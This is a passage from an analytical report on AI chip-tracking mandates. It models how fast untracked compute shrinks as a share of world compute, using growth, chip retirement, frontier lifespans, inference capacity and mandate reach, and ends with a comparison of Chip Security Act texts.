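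The formula should be compared only with the estimate's four years of deployment. If every new chip carried the mechanism from the first day and additions grew 2.5-fold a year, chips without it would hold less than 3% of compute after four years, which would be a demanding definition of "sufficiently widespread". If the phrase means 90% of compute, four years corresponds to growth of only about 1.8-fold a year. The most likely explanation seems to be that the estimate also allows for a gradual rollout, with manufacturers adding the mechanism to one product after another. That delay would apply much less to a registry, which can list every model from the start.

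In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for rules built into AI hardware as an alternative to restricting access to AI models, but doesn't estimate how many years the transition would take. Gomes expects older chips to stay in use for a substantial period, leaving a significant fraction of the world's compute outside the rules. If all new AI chips had the rules built in, that fraction would shrink as the new chips spread. Gomes concludes that the rules can be effective without universal coverage, as long as they govern the new compute entering the market.

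This is the same reasoning as in the basic model, whose formula puts the "significant fraction" at 16% after two years and 6.4% after three, assuming 2.5-fold annual growth. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol and to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both allowed several years for the transition while new production had to meet stricter standards. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because those phase-outs aimed to end the use of the old products altogether, while in this model the old chips all keep running and only their share falls.

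### What a delay does

Time in the formula runs from the day new chips begin to comply. If the mandate requires hardware that nobody has yet developed, companies will keep selling untracked chips in the meantime. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the longer such mechanisms take, the more chips there will be without them, and that those chips will be harder to govern.

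In the model, a delay of d years multiplies the untracked stock by g^d, where g is the annual growth factor. At 2.5-fold annual growth, waiting from January 2026 to January 2027 alone raises the stock from 20 million to 50 million H100e. If the mandate then had to wait for CNAS's 18 months of development, it would start in mid-2028 with about 200 million H100e untracked. If development took four years, it would start with almost 2 billion.

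In each case the untracked share would still fall to 10% two and a half years after the start, because the size of the installed base cancels out of the formula. A forecast that gives only the share therefore leaves out most of the harm from waiting. The remaining 10% would be 50 million H100e in mid-2029 if the mandate started in January 2027, but 200 million H100e around the end of 2030 if it started in mid-2028.

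O'Gara and colleagues conclude that mechanisms requiring major changes to chip design look less promising, since they could take several years to reach production. They consider methods that also work on existing chips especially valuable. CNAS similarly suggests starting with firmware updates for exported chips. Ansari adds another reason not to wait. Hardware rules are feasible because a few companies now dominate chip manufacturing, and that concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the hardware. A basic registry needs no new hardware, so it could begin while engineers were still working on the other mechanisms.

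## How much does the retirement of old chips speed this up?

The forecasts so far assume that old chips run forever. But chips break and owners replace them, and because the chips sold before a mandate are the oldest, most of the chips lost early on are untracked. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts 3 to 6 years. As long as sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a lifespan in that range brings the 10% mark forward by at most half a year. Retirement matters far more if growth slows a lot.

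"Retirement" can mean several things. A chip can fail. Its owner can write its value down to zero in the accounts while still using it. An owner short of power or floor space can replace a working chip with one that earns more. Or the owner can sell the chip, which probably keeps working elsewhere. The world loses compute only when a chip breaks beyond repair or somebody switches it off for good.

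### How often chips fail

Individual AI chips fail much less often than the frequent interruptions in large training runs may suggest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI attributes 268 failures in that run to the GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells). That is roughly one failure per GPU every nine years, which is equivalent to about 11% of GPUs failing each year.

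The share of GPUs permanently lost must be lower, because many failures do no permanent damage. *Leto* (2026), which describes a way to resume training after a fault, separates failures that leave the hardware usable from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. A memory error, for instance, can crash the program running on a GPU but leave the GPU usable. *Leto* also cites a finding that H100s suffer uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. That ratio is not a measure of how much faster they wear out, and the H100s in question had more than twice as much memory, which may explain much of the difference.

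Later data from Meta are consistent with this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or roughly one per server every 14 months. It attributes just under a third of these to the GPUs and their memory, and much of the rest to storage drives, network cables, software bugs and maintenance. *SAKURAONE* (2026) records 21 faults in three months on a smaller cluster. Restarting the affected server cleared most of them within minutes, and only three required replacement parts, in one case a tray of GPUs.

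The highest failure rate comes from IBM, which had hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, that rate would remove between a fifth and almost half of the hardware each year. Vendors do repair it, so the figure is a better guide to maintenance costs than to how long chips last.

Older supercomputers provide a longer record. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Over nearly seven years, 22% of them either lost contact with the host computer or had an uncorrectable memory error, the two failures the paper studies. Epoch AI cites an earlier study of Titan that found a much higher rate, one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. This may be partly because *SSH-Net* uses a cleaned subset of the records. The full set covers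 more than 30,000 GPUs, but Titan held 18,688 at a time, so its operators seem to have replaced many.

Titan's successor, Summit, apparently did better. On his blog, Goedecke writes that it ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and that he found no evidence that its operators had to replace them wholesale. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that most chips can last through six years of heavy use.

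In its model of Nvidia's total computing power, Epoch AI assumes that chips last five years on average, roughly the midpoint between 2.9 and 9, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Under that assumption, about one chip in eleven still works after seven years. Epoch AI considers both 2.9 and 9 to be lower bounds, so chips may well last longer than this if only failure retires them. When it tried average lives of three and nine years, total computing power grew 2.3-fold a year in both cases, and the shorter life reduced the total by only about a quarter.

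### Write-offs, and the argument over them

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one, so the longer schedule makes early profits look better. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of stretching their schedules. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports Burry's estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

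An operator can keep running a chip after its value in the accounts reaches zero, or unplug it three years before then. The dispute matters here only because it made people look for evidence of how long old chips stay useful.

*AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes the most detailed case for Burry's side. It responds to Nvidia's argument that chips move on to less demanding work after a year or two at the frontier, which would justify writing them off over five or six years. It argues that there are probably too few buyers for this. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and anyone buying a used H100 also needs power, cooling and the expertise to run it, which are largely held by the same companies that are trying to sell.

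The note also explains why an owner might scrap a working chip. Suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour, and a new one earns $6 an hour but uses twice the power. An operator with spare power runs both. An operator with no spare power must choose between two old chips, which together earn $4 an hour, and one new chip, which earns $6. Replacing the old chips is worthwhile if the extra $2 an hour covers the cost of the new one. When the note appeared, H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of over $8, and A100s for $1.35. The note treated these prices as barely above running costs and predicted that H100s would become uneconomical in power-limited data centres once Nvidia's Blackwell chips had spread.

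The investment research firm Alpine Macro disagreed. According to Ma, it argued that running models for users often doesn't require the latest hardware, and that Google was still using seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. It added that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. If so, an old chip's useful capacity can grow while its H100e rating stays the same.

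### Rents in 2026

So far, events in 2026 have supported Alpine Macro's view. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents and attributed it to surging demand for AI models and fundraising by AI companies. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that by August an H100 rented for nearly $3 an hour, up from just under $2 at the start of the year. A Blackwell B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour. That is about twice the rent of an H100, whereas the Princeton note cites an index in which Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient.

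In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures showing that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Two reports on the figures agree that rents for older chips rose, but differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a rise of 35% for the H100, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. iXBT also reports rises of 9% to 143%, depending on the chip. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents stood above a six-year depreciation path, so one of them has probably confused the two measures.

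Rental prices have held up less well for the oldest chips. Ekrem Sarı of the technology research site AIMultiple tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers post. The median price for chips from before 2020, such as the V100 and P100, fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Some cloud companies, mostly smaller ones, still rent out the pre-2020 chips. The medians depend partly on which listings are up in a given month.

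Rental prices are indirect evidence because they measure demand, but nobody seems to publish counts of retired chips. Operators short of power may also replace old chips that still rent well. Sarı's median rental price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 over the same two years, so an operator with no spare power now gives up more by keeping an old chip than it did in 2024. An owner with enough power still has good reason to keep an H100 or an A100 running, and five or six years of service looks more plausible at the end of 2026 than it did when Burry made his accusation.

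### Resale moves chips around

Some estimates of a chip's service life cover only the time its first owner keeps it. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *DumpsterCluster* that data centres typically replace GPUs after about three years, in line with warranty periods. Many of these chips still work and end up on the second-hand market. By March 2026 a V100 that had cost $10,000 in 2018 sold for about $60, and an A100 that had cost $12,000 in 2020 sold for about $1,900.

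A test cluster of 128 used V100s cost about $32,000 to build, roughly the price of a single new H100. Its builders tested each GPU before installing it and kept 10% spare capacity. The cluster ran for a year and could serve a language model with 70 billion parameters. But old chips use far more electricity for each word they produce, so the savings on hardware pay off only where power is cheap.

A model that retired every chip after three years would leave out these V100s, even though they are still part of the world's compute. Any that started out untracked stay untracked unless the mandate makes second-hand buyers register them. Epoch AI considers the amount of second-hand compute small. If the average GPU spends three years with its first owner and total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total (1 ÷ 2.3³).

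### Adding retirement to the model

There are two simple ways to put retirement into the formula for the untracked share. One is to assume that the same fraction of chips leaves service each year, whatever their age. This suits random failures. If the yearly rate is d, the installed base shrinks to e^(−dt) of its original size after t years, where e is about 2.718. The whole stock still grows by the factor g each year, because additions and retirements both grow at that rate. Dividing one by the other gives

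untracked share after t years = e^(−dt) ÷ g^t = e^(−(ln g + d)t)

Retirement adds d to ln g, the rate at which growth dilutes the old chips, which is 0.92 at g = 2.5. Even if every GPU failure in the Llama 3 run had been permanent, d would be only 0.11, and the time for old chips to fall to 10% of compute would drop from 2.5 years to 2.2.

The other way is to give every chip the same service life of L years, which suits planned replacement. Call the installed base S, counting every chip ever delivered. After t years, the chips delivered more than L years ago have gone. That leaves S × (1 − g^(t−L)) of untracked compute in a total stock of S × (g^t − g^(t−L)). Dividing again gives

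untracked share after t years = (g^(−t) − g^(−L)) ÷ (1 − g^(−L))

until year L, when the last untracked chip leaves service and the share drops to zero. This table gives the years until the share reaches 10%:

| Growth in yearly additions | No retirement | Six-year life | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2x | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.5x | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
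| 1.2x | 12.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

If chips retire after five years, tracked chips reach 90% of compute about a month sooner when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and more than eight years sooner when it grows 1.2-fold. Retirement matters less under fast growth because most installed chips are new. For example, if a mandate starts in January 2027 under 2.5-fold growth, about 42 million of the 50 million untracked H100e will have arrived in 2025 and 2026. Growth alone would cut the untracked share to 10% by July 2029. By then, only the chips delivered before July 2024, about 5 million H100e, would have retired.

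A quick test of whether retirement matters is to calculate the share of compute that old, untracked chips would still provide after one service life if none were retired. This share is g^(−L), where g is the annual growth factor of total compute and L is the service life in years. With 2.5-fold annual growth and a five-year life, it is 1%, so growth makes the old chips' share very small before most of them wear out. With 1.2-fold growth, it is 40%, and eliminating that remaining share depends on retirement. Service life therefore becomes important if chip sales stall.

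The two versions of the model can give different results even when the average chip life is the same. A constant retirement rate of d = 0.2 also gives an average life of five years, but the share then takes 2.1 years to reach 10% at 2.5-fold growth and 6.0 years at 1.2-fold growth. The share reaches 10% sooner than in the other version when growth is fast, because a constant rate retires some of the many young chips straight away. It takes longer when growth is slow, because a few chips survive for ten years or more. Actual retirement probably falls between the two, with some early failures, many replacements after a few years and a few chips that last much longer.

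Retirement does more for the amount of untracked compute than for its share. Without it, the 50 million H100e in the January 2027 example never shrink. With a five-year life they do:

| End of year | Untracked compute, five-year life | Untracked share, five-year life | Untracked share, no retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 49 million H100e | 39% | 40% |
| 2028 | 47 million H100e | 15% | 16% |
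| 2029 | 42 million H100e | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 2030 | 30 million H100e | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2031 | none | 0% | 1.0% |

Most of the decline comes in the last two years, when the chips from 2025 and 2026 reach the end of their lives. A government worried about the absolute amount of hidden compute would have to wait about four years before retirement reduced it much. The estimate of zero at the end of 2031 is too low, since some chips will certainly last longer than five years.

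### When owners keep the untracked chips

Both formulas assume that owners treat tracked and untracked chips of the same age alike. A mandate gives some owners a reason not to, because an untracked chip is worth more to a smuggler or to a developer hiding a training run. There seem to be no market data yet on the size of this premium, but this kind of demand already exists. Alpine Macro expected the black market to keep supplying China with chips that China cannot make in sufficient numbers itself.

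Chinese rental prices also suggest that people hold on to chips when new ones are hard to get. The market-data company SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports that the lowest rent for A100 servers in the Yangtze River Delta rose 8.6% as customers took up the remaining stock. It also mentions four-to-five-year leases on H100 servers, which would keep a chip leased in 2026 in use until 2030 or 2031. Another SMM bulletin, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, lists an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan, though SMM cautions that this was a single quote. At the region's highest monthly rent of 85,000 yuan, the buyer would need 40 months to earn that back, before paying for electricity.

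Retirement can even raise the untracked share if owners scrap mostly tracked chips. Suppose a country has 100 tracked and 100 untracked chips of the same age, and their owners scrap half of them. If they choose at random, about 50 of each remain and the untracked share stays at about 50%. If they scrap 80 tracked chips and 20 untracked ones, the share rises to 80%, even though the number of untracked chips falls from 100 to 80.

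Owners are unlikely to scrap many tracked chips in the first few years of a mandate, because those chips are all new. They could, however, keep untracked chips past their normal retirement date during those years. In the extreme case, owners retire every tracked chip after five years and never retire an untracked one. The time to 10% then goes back up only from 2.4 years to 2.5 at 2.5-fold growth, but from 4.2 years to 12 at 1.2-fold growth.

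Hoarding is more worrying when measured as an amount than as a share of world compute. If owners kept a tenth of the January 2027 installed base running indefinitely, they would have 5 million H100e. That would be about 0.1% of world compute at the end of 2031 if growth held up, but it is a quarter to a third of what Dean expects each of the largest AI companies to have at the end of 2027. These chips would also be more likely than average to belong to people with something to hide. The used V100 cluster suggests that old chips can do useful work for anyone willing to pay the electricity bill, although Cao and colleagues used it to run models, not train them.

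Hoarders would still lose chips to breakdowns. At the failure rate seen in Llama 3's training, about 58% of their chips would be working after five years without repairs. Legitimate owners can keep more of their chips working by sending faulty hardware back to the vendor, but someone hiding chips may avoid this because the vendor could check the serial numbers. A mandate could require manufacturers to register any older chip that comes in for repair.

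## When does older hardware stop counting for frontier AI?

An old chip can keep running for years after the leading AI companies stop training their best models on it. If a mandate mainly targets frontier AI, untracked chips therefore lose importance before they wear out. How much earlier depends on what an old chip can still contribute. The forecasts so far measure chips by peak 8-bit operations per second, which often overstates that contribution.

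### What peak operations leave out

A chip works at its peak rate only while data reaches its arithmetic units fast enough. To produce each word of a language model's output, the chip has to read many of the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can generate text. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and therefore counts as one H100e, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads from it about 40% faster.

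Memory size matters too, because a large model may not fit on one server. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Its owner would have to split the model across two servers, and the connection between servers is much slower than the links inside one.

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks of Blackwell chips running this model. Based on its specifications, the newer rack should be at most 1.5 times as fast. In tests it was up to 2.83 times as fast, because its larger memory allows the work to be divided more efficiently.

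In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, each chip in the newer Blackwell rack produces 12 to 19 times as many tokens (pieces of words) per second as an H200, depending on how quickly each user needs the reply, even though its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference arises because the rack links 72 chips closely enough to share one model, whereas an H200 server usually links eight.

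Older chips can also fall behind because they don't support newer number formats. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have circuits for calculating with 4-bit floating-point numbers, which its older chips lack. An older chip can store a model in this format to save memory, but it must convert the numbers before using them, so it doesn't calculate any faster. Google's TPUv7 doesn't support the format natively either, according to SemiAnalysis, though its successor, the TPUv8i, does. This disadvantage takes time to matter, since Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely.

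An operator with a fixed power supply also cares about how much work it gets from each megawatt, which can't be read from a chip's peak speed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Blackwell systems did far better than Hopper systems. Nvidia says the lead over the H200 is up to 20-fold, but that is its own best case, on one model at one speed setting.

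Data on whole sites suggest a slower underlying trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten. These rates imply that H100e per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year at the largest sites.

### How long chip designs stay at the frontier

Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using a chip design to train frontier models. This "frontier lifespan" runs from the design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The data cover 149 frontier models and 14 commercial chip designs.

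A design still in use has no known end date, so Epoch AI dropped any design behind a frontier model published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern design were shorter than that. This left 12 designs:

| Designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's V100 and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
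| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |

The newer group is the better guide to the future, since its designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, against 2.1 for the older designs. But five designs are a very small sample, so one more could move the median noticeably, and the two that Epoch AI dropped may turn out to have long lives. The data on which chips trained which models are also incomplete. In its discussion of missing data, Epoch AI counts 88 frontier models, not 149, and knows the chips used for only 64 of them. It thinks nine of the rest could affect the results.

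The measured lifespan starts when a chip design is released, which may be long before anyone buys a particular chip. A chip bought two years after its design came out has only 1.9 years of frontier use left, given the median lifespan. The measured lifespan ends when a model is published, weeks or months after training ended, so the chips' actual working time at the frontier is slightly shorter.

The H100 would hardly count as frontier hardware by the time a mandate started in January 2027. Nvidia released it in 2022, and the median of 3.9 years from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it would end in 2026. Nvidia first sold Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so the last frontier model trained on them would appear in late 2028 at the median, with a range from spring 2027 to mid-2029. Since most of the installed base will have arrived in 2025 and 2026, much of it would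 stay relevant for the mandate's first two years.

The fixed-life formula for retirement can turn this into a share, with frontier life in place of service life. If owners bought every chip on the day of its release, each would have 3.9 years at the frontier. If Nvidia sells a design for about three years and the average buyer comes halfway through, the figure is nearer 2.4 years. With additions growing 2.5-fold a year, the untracked shares are:

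| Years after the mandate starts | All compute | Frontier compute, 3.9 years of use | Frontier compute, 2.4 years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 0% |

The untracked share of frontier-relevant compute falls to 10% after 1.8 to 2.3 years, compared with 2.5 years for all compute. The gain is modest for the same reason that retirement made little difference.

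The study has a more basic limit as evidence about untracked chips, because it records the choices of companies that could buy something better. Those companies abandoned old designs because newer ones were cheaper to run or finished jobs faster. A developer who cannot get new chips, or who wants to avoid the registry, might train on old ones for much longer. The zero in the last column means that the leading companies would have switched to newer chips, though the old ones might still be capable of large training runs.

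### Measuring the capacity to run agents

Frontier developers need chips both to train models and to run them once trained, which is called inference. AI agents have made inference much more compute-intensive. Nvidia, citing figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, says a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on this kind of work by estimating how many agent requests each can handle at once. Each request in the calculation has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The score therefore depends on memory, links and number formats as well as arithmetic. A GB300, the Blackwell chip in the racks above, scores eight times as high as an H200.

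Applied to chip sales, the index puts growth in agentic inference capacity at 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Blackwell chips account for most of the gap. By mid-2026, they made up 50% of the world's 8-bit compute but about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity.

With a growth factor of 4.6, untracked chips would fall to 10% in 1.5 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(4.6)) instead of 2.5.

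However, 4.6 is the growth factor for the total stock. Additions grew more slowly, with the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 adding 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. The stock grew faster than additions because the older chips contributed so little by this measure, and it cannot keep doing so. The better growth factor for a forecast is therefore 3.3, which gives 1.9 years.

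Even that may be too fast for a mandate that starts in 2027. The GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the H200, but Epoch AI's model gives Nvidia's next chip, the Rubin-generation VR200, only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. Dean's forecast implies that Rubin will have about 2.4 times Blackwell's peak operations, so the two measures nearly agree for this step. If growth in added inference capacity dropped from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold after mid-2026, a January 2027 mandate would take about 2.4 years to cut the untracked share to 10%.

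The index helps so little here because a 2027 mandate would start after the jump to Blackwell, leaving the Blackwell chips sold by then untracked. If a mandate had begun in mid-2025, untracked chips would have held 38% of 8-bit compute a year later but only 22% of inference capacity, because most of the Blackwell chips would have been tracked.

The index is also calculated from specifications, and it ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it on the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The eightfold ratio would still hold if the H200 fell short by the same proportion, and SemiAnalysis's measured gap of 12 to 19 times suggests that eight is not too high. However, Epoch AI's calculation assumes an unusually demanding workload. Its requests are about ten times as long as those in Artificial Analysis's test, which average about 27,000 tokens,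 and shorter requests benefit less from large memories.

8-bit compute still seems the safer default for forecasting. It has a longer record, and for the chips due in 2027 the choice of measure makes a difference of only months.

### What better software changes

Better algorithms let existing chips do more useful work, but they don't by themselves change anyone's share of total compute. If 50 million H100e are untracked and 450 million are tracked, the untracked share is 10%. A new method that doubles every chip's output is equivalent to raising these numbers to 100 million and 900 million, which leaves the untracked share at 10%.

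Older chips would count for less if a method needed a feature they lack. If only tracked chips had that feature, the world would have the equivalent of 50 million untracked chips and 900 million tracked ones, and the untracked share of compute would fall to 5.3%. A 4-bit method would not have this effect in 2027, because Blackwell chips sold before the mandate can use it too. The feature would have to be new in Rubin or a later generation.

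Software can also make up for weak hardware. Long agent sessions fill a chip's memory with the KV cache, the model's record of the text so far. SemiAnalysis describes systems that move parts of this cache to the server's ordinary memory or drives, though this is hard to do efficiently. Such methods probably help most on chips with the least memory, which are often older ones.

So the formula can leave general progress in algorithms out. A forecast of what the untracked chips could do cannot.

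### Compared with the largest data centre

A frontier training run usually needs many chips in one place, so it is useful to compare the untracked stock with the largest single data centre. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre's capacity doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 (Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company) to 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus site). Based on construction plans, Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million that July.

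The 50 million untracked H100e in the January 2027 example would be about 45 times the capacity of Colossus 2. By January 2028, the largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100e, and the untracked stock would be less than 14 times that. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, one site would match the entire untracked stock around the end of 2029.

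That date is probably much too early. Extending the seven-month trend to January 2028 gives about 5 million H100e, well above the 3.7 million in Hyperion's plans. Power is an even bigger obstacle. Even if chips became more efficient at the rate Dean projects, a site with 50 million H100e would draw about 17 gigawatts in late 2029. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, the record holder in spring 2026, at 1.1 gigawatts.

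The comparison is also between chips scattered around the world and chips in one building. Someone would need to gather about 2% of the untracked stock to match Colossus 2 at the start of 2027, and over 7% to match Hyperion a year later. The supply of untracked chips stays fixed, so the number that anyone working in secret would need to gather more than triples in that year.

However, some of the untracked chips would already be concentrated in large data centers. Every chip in Colossus 2 on the day the mandate begins, for example, would be untracked. The site would still be easy to find, because Epoch AI monitors large data centers using satellite images and building permits. Its database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A government could deal with the biggest untracked sites by inspecting them.

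### A small share can still be a large amount

Whether the remaining untracked compute matters depends on whether the danger comes from keeping up with the frontier or from reaching a fixed level of capability.

If frontier training runs keep growing at their recent rate, an untracked cluster that was competitive at the start of a mandate would fall far behind within two years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat it in roughly five months, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. The same cluster would need about two years for a run five times as large, and about ten years for one 25 times as large.

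The share is also the right measure when people with untracked chips compete directly with everyone else, as when their AI agents attack computer networks that other agents defend. Two years into the mandate, untracked chips make up 16% of 8-bit compute, or 9% of inference capacity if additions to that capacity grow 3.3-fold a year. The defenders then have a large advantage in numbers, provided that the owners of tracked chips spend enough of their capacity on defence.

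The outlook is much less reassuring if the concern is a fixed level of capability. The Grok 4 run could be repeated with 100,000 H100s, which is 0.2% of the untracked stock in January 2027. If a model of that size were dangerous in the wrong hands, cutting the untracked share to 10%, or even 1%, would still leave enough chips to train one.

Old chips also become more capable in absolute terms as software improves. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. AI chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the remaining tenfold drop must come from better models and software, and perhaps from lower profit margins. In its analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's frontier quickly.

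This price trend is much weaker evidence than the chip data. It tracks the cost of running models, not training them, to answer multiple-choice science questions at a set accuracy, and it has real data only from 2023 onwards. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for the fall in price, depending on the level of performance. A steady tenfold gain from software is therefore only a rough guide to what old hardware could do.

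Still, even if the trend holds only roughly, it outweighs everything that shrinks the untracked stock. Suppose that running a dangerous service takes 100,000 H100e in January 2027. The 50 million H100e of untracked chips could then support 500 copies. If software cuts the requirement tenfold a year, the service needs only 1,000 H100e by January 2029, and the same chips could support 50,000 copies. With a five-year service life, retirement would have removed only about 3 million H100e by then.

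A fall in the untracked share of compute would do little to reassure a government worried about such a service. The government would need to know how many old chips are left, who has them, and how small a group of them is still worth looking for.

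## How much of the new compute would a mandate reach?

The forecasts so far assume that a mandate tracks every new chip, which no real law is likely to do. Some chips fall outside its wording, some stay in places where it doesn't apply, and some of the checks fail. Reach, written c, is the fraction of newly added compute that the mandate applies to and successfully tracks. It can matter more than the growth rate, because growth reduces the share of compute from chips sold before the mandate but not the share from new chips that the mandate misses.

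### Adding reach to the formula

In the January 2027 example, the world starts with 50 million untracked H100e, and additions grow 2.5-fold a year. Companies add 75 million H100e in the first year. If the mandate reaches 95% of new compute, about 71 million of these are tracked and 4 million are not. The untracked total rises to 54 million out of 125 million, or 43%, compared with 40% if the mandate reached all new compute.

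More generally, an installed base of S grows to S × g^t after t years, so S × (g^t − 1) of the stock is new. The mandate tracks a fraction c of that. Dividing by the whole stock gives a tracked share of c(1 − g^(−t)), and the rest is untracked:

untracked share after t years = 1 − c(1 − g^(−t))

As the years pass, g^(−t) shrinks towards zero and the untracked share approaches 1 − c. It never falls below that floor. Solving for the time to reach a target share f gives

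years to reach share f = −ln(1 − (1 − f)/c) ÷ ln g

which has no answer if f is at or below the floor. At 2.5-fold growth:

| Reach (c) | Floor | Years to 50% | Years to 25% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 2.0 | never |
| 75% | 25% | 1.2 | never | never |
| 28% | 72% | never | never | never |

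Small differences in the mandate's reach hardly change how long the untracked share takes to fall to 50%, but they greatly change how long it takes to get close to its floor, which is the share of new compute the mandate misses. The untracked share falls to 10% in 4.2 years if the mandate reaches 92% of new compute and in 4.9 years if it reaches 91%, but it never falls that far if the mandate reaches only 90%.

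Retirement doesn't lower the floor either. If the mandate misses 5% of new chips, 5% of the stock will still be untracked after every chip from before the mandate has been retired. The amount of untracked compute also grows instead of staying fixed. With a reach of 95% and no retirement, it rises from 50 million H100e at the start of 2027 to about 87 million at the end of 2029.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

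Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on certain chips. The chips would need it before anyone exported them, re-exported them from one foreign country to another, or transferred them within a foreign country. The bill defined the chips by their entries in the US export-control list, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers containing them.

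The 180-day deadline is out of date. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows that the committee gave Commerce a full year. The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, kept the one-year deadline in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a similar text he offered that June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

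| Step | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of chips sent or transferred abroad | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | Commerce must impose it within 180 days | Commerce may include it in a rule due within one year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory within two years of the assessment | Optional within two years of the assessment |

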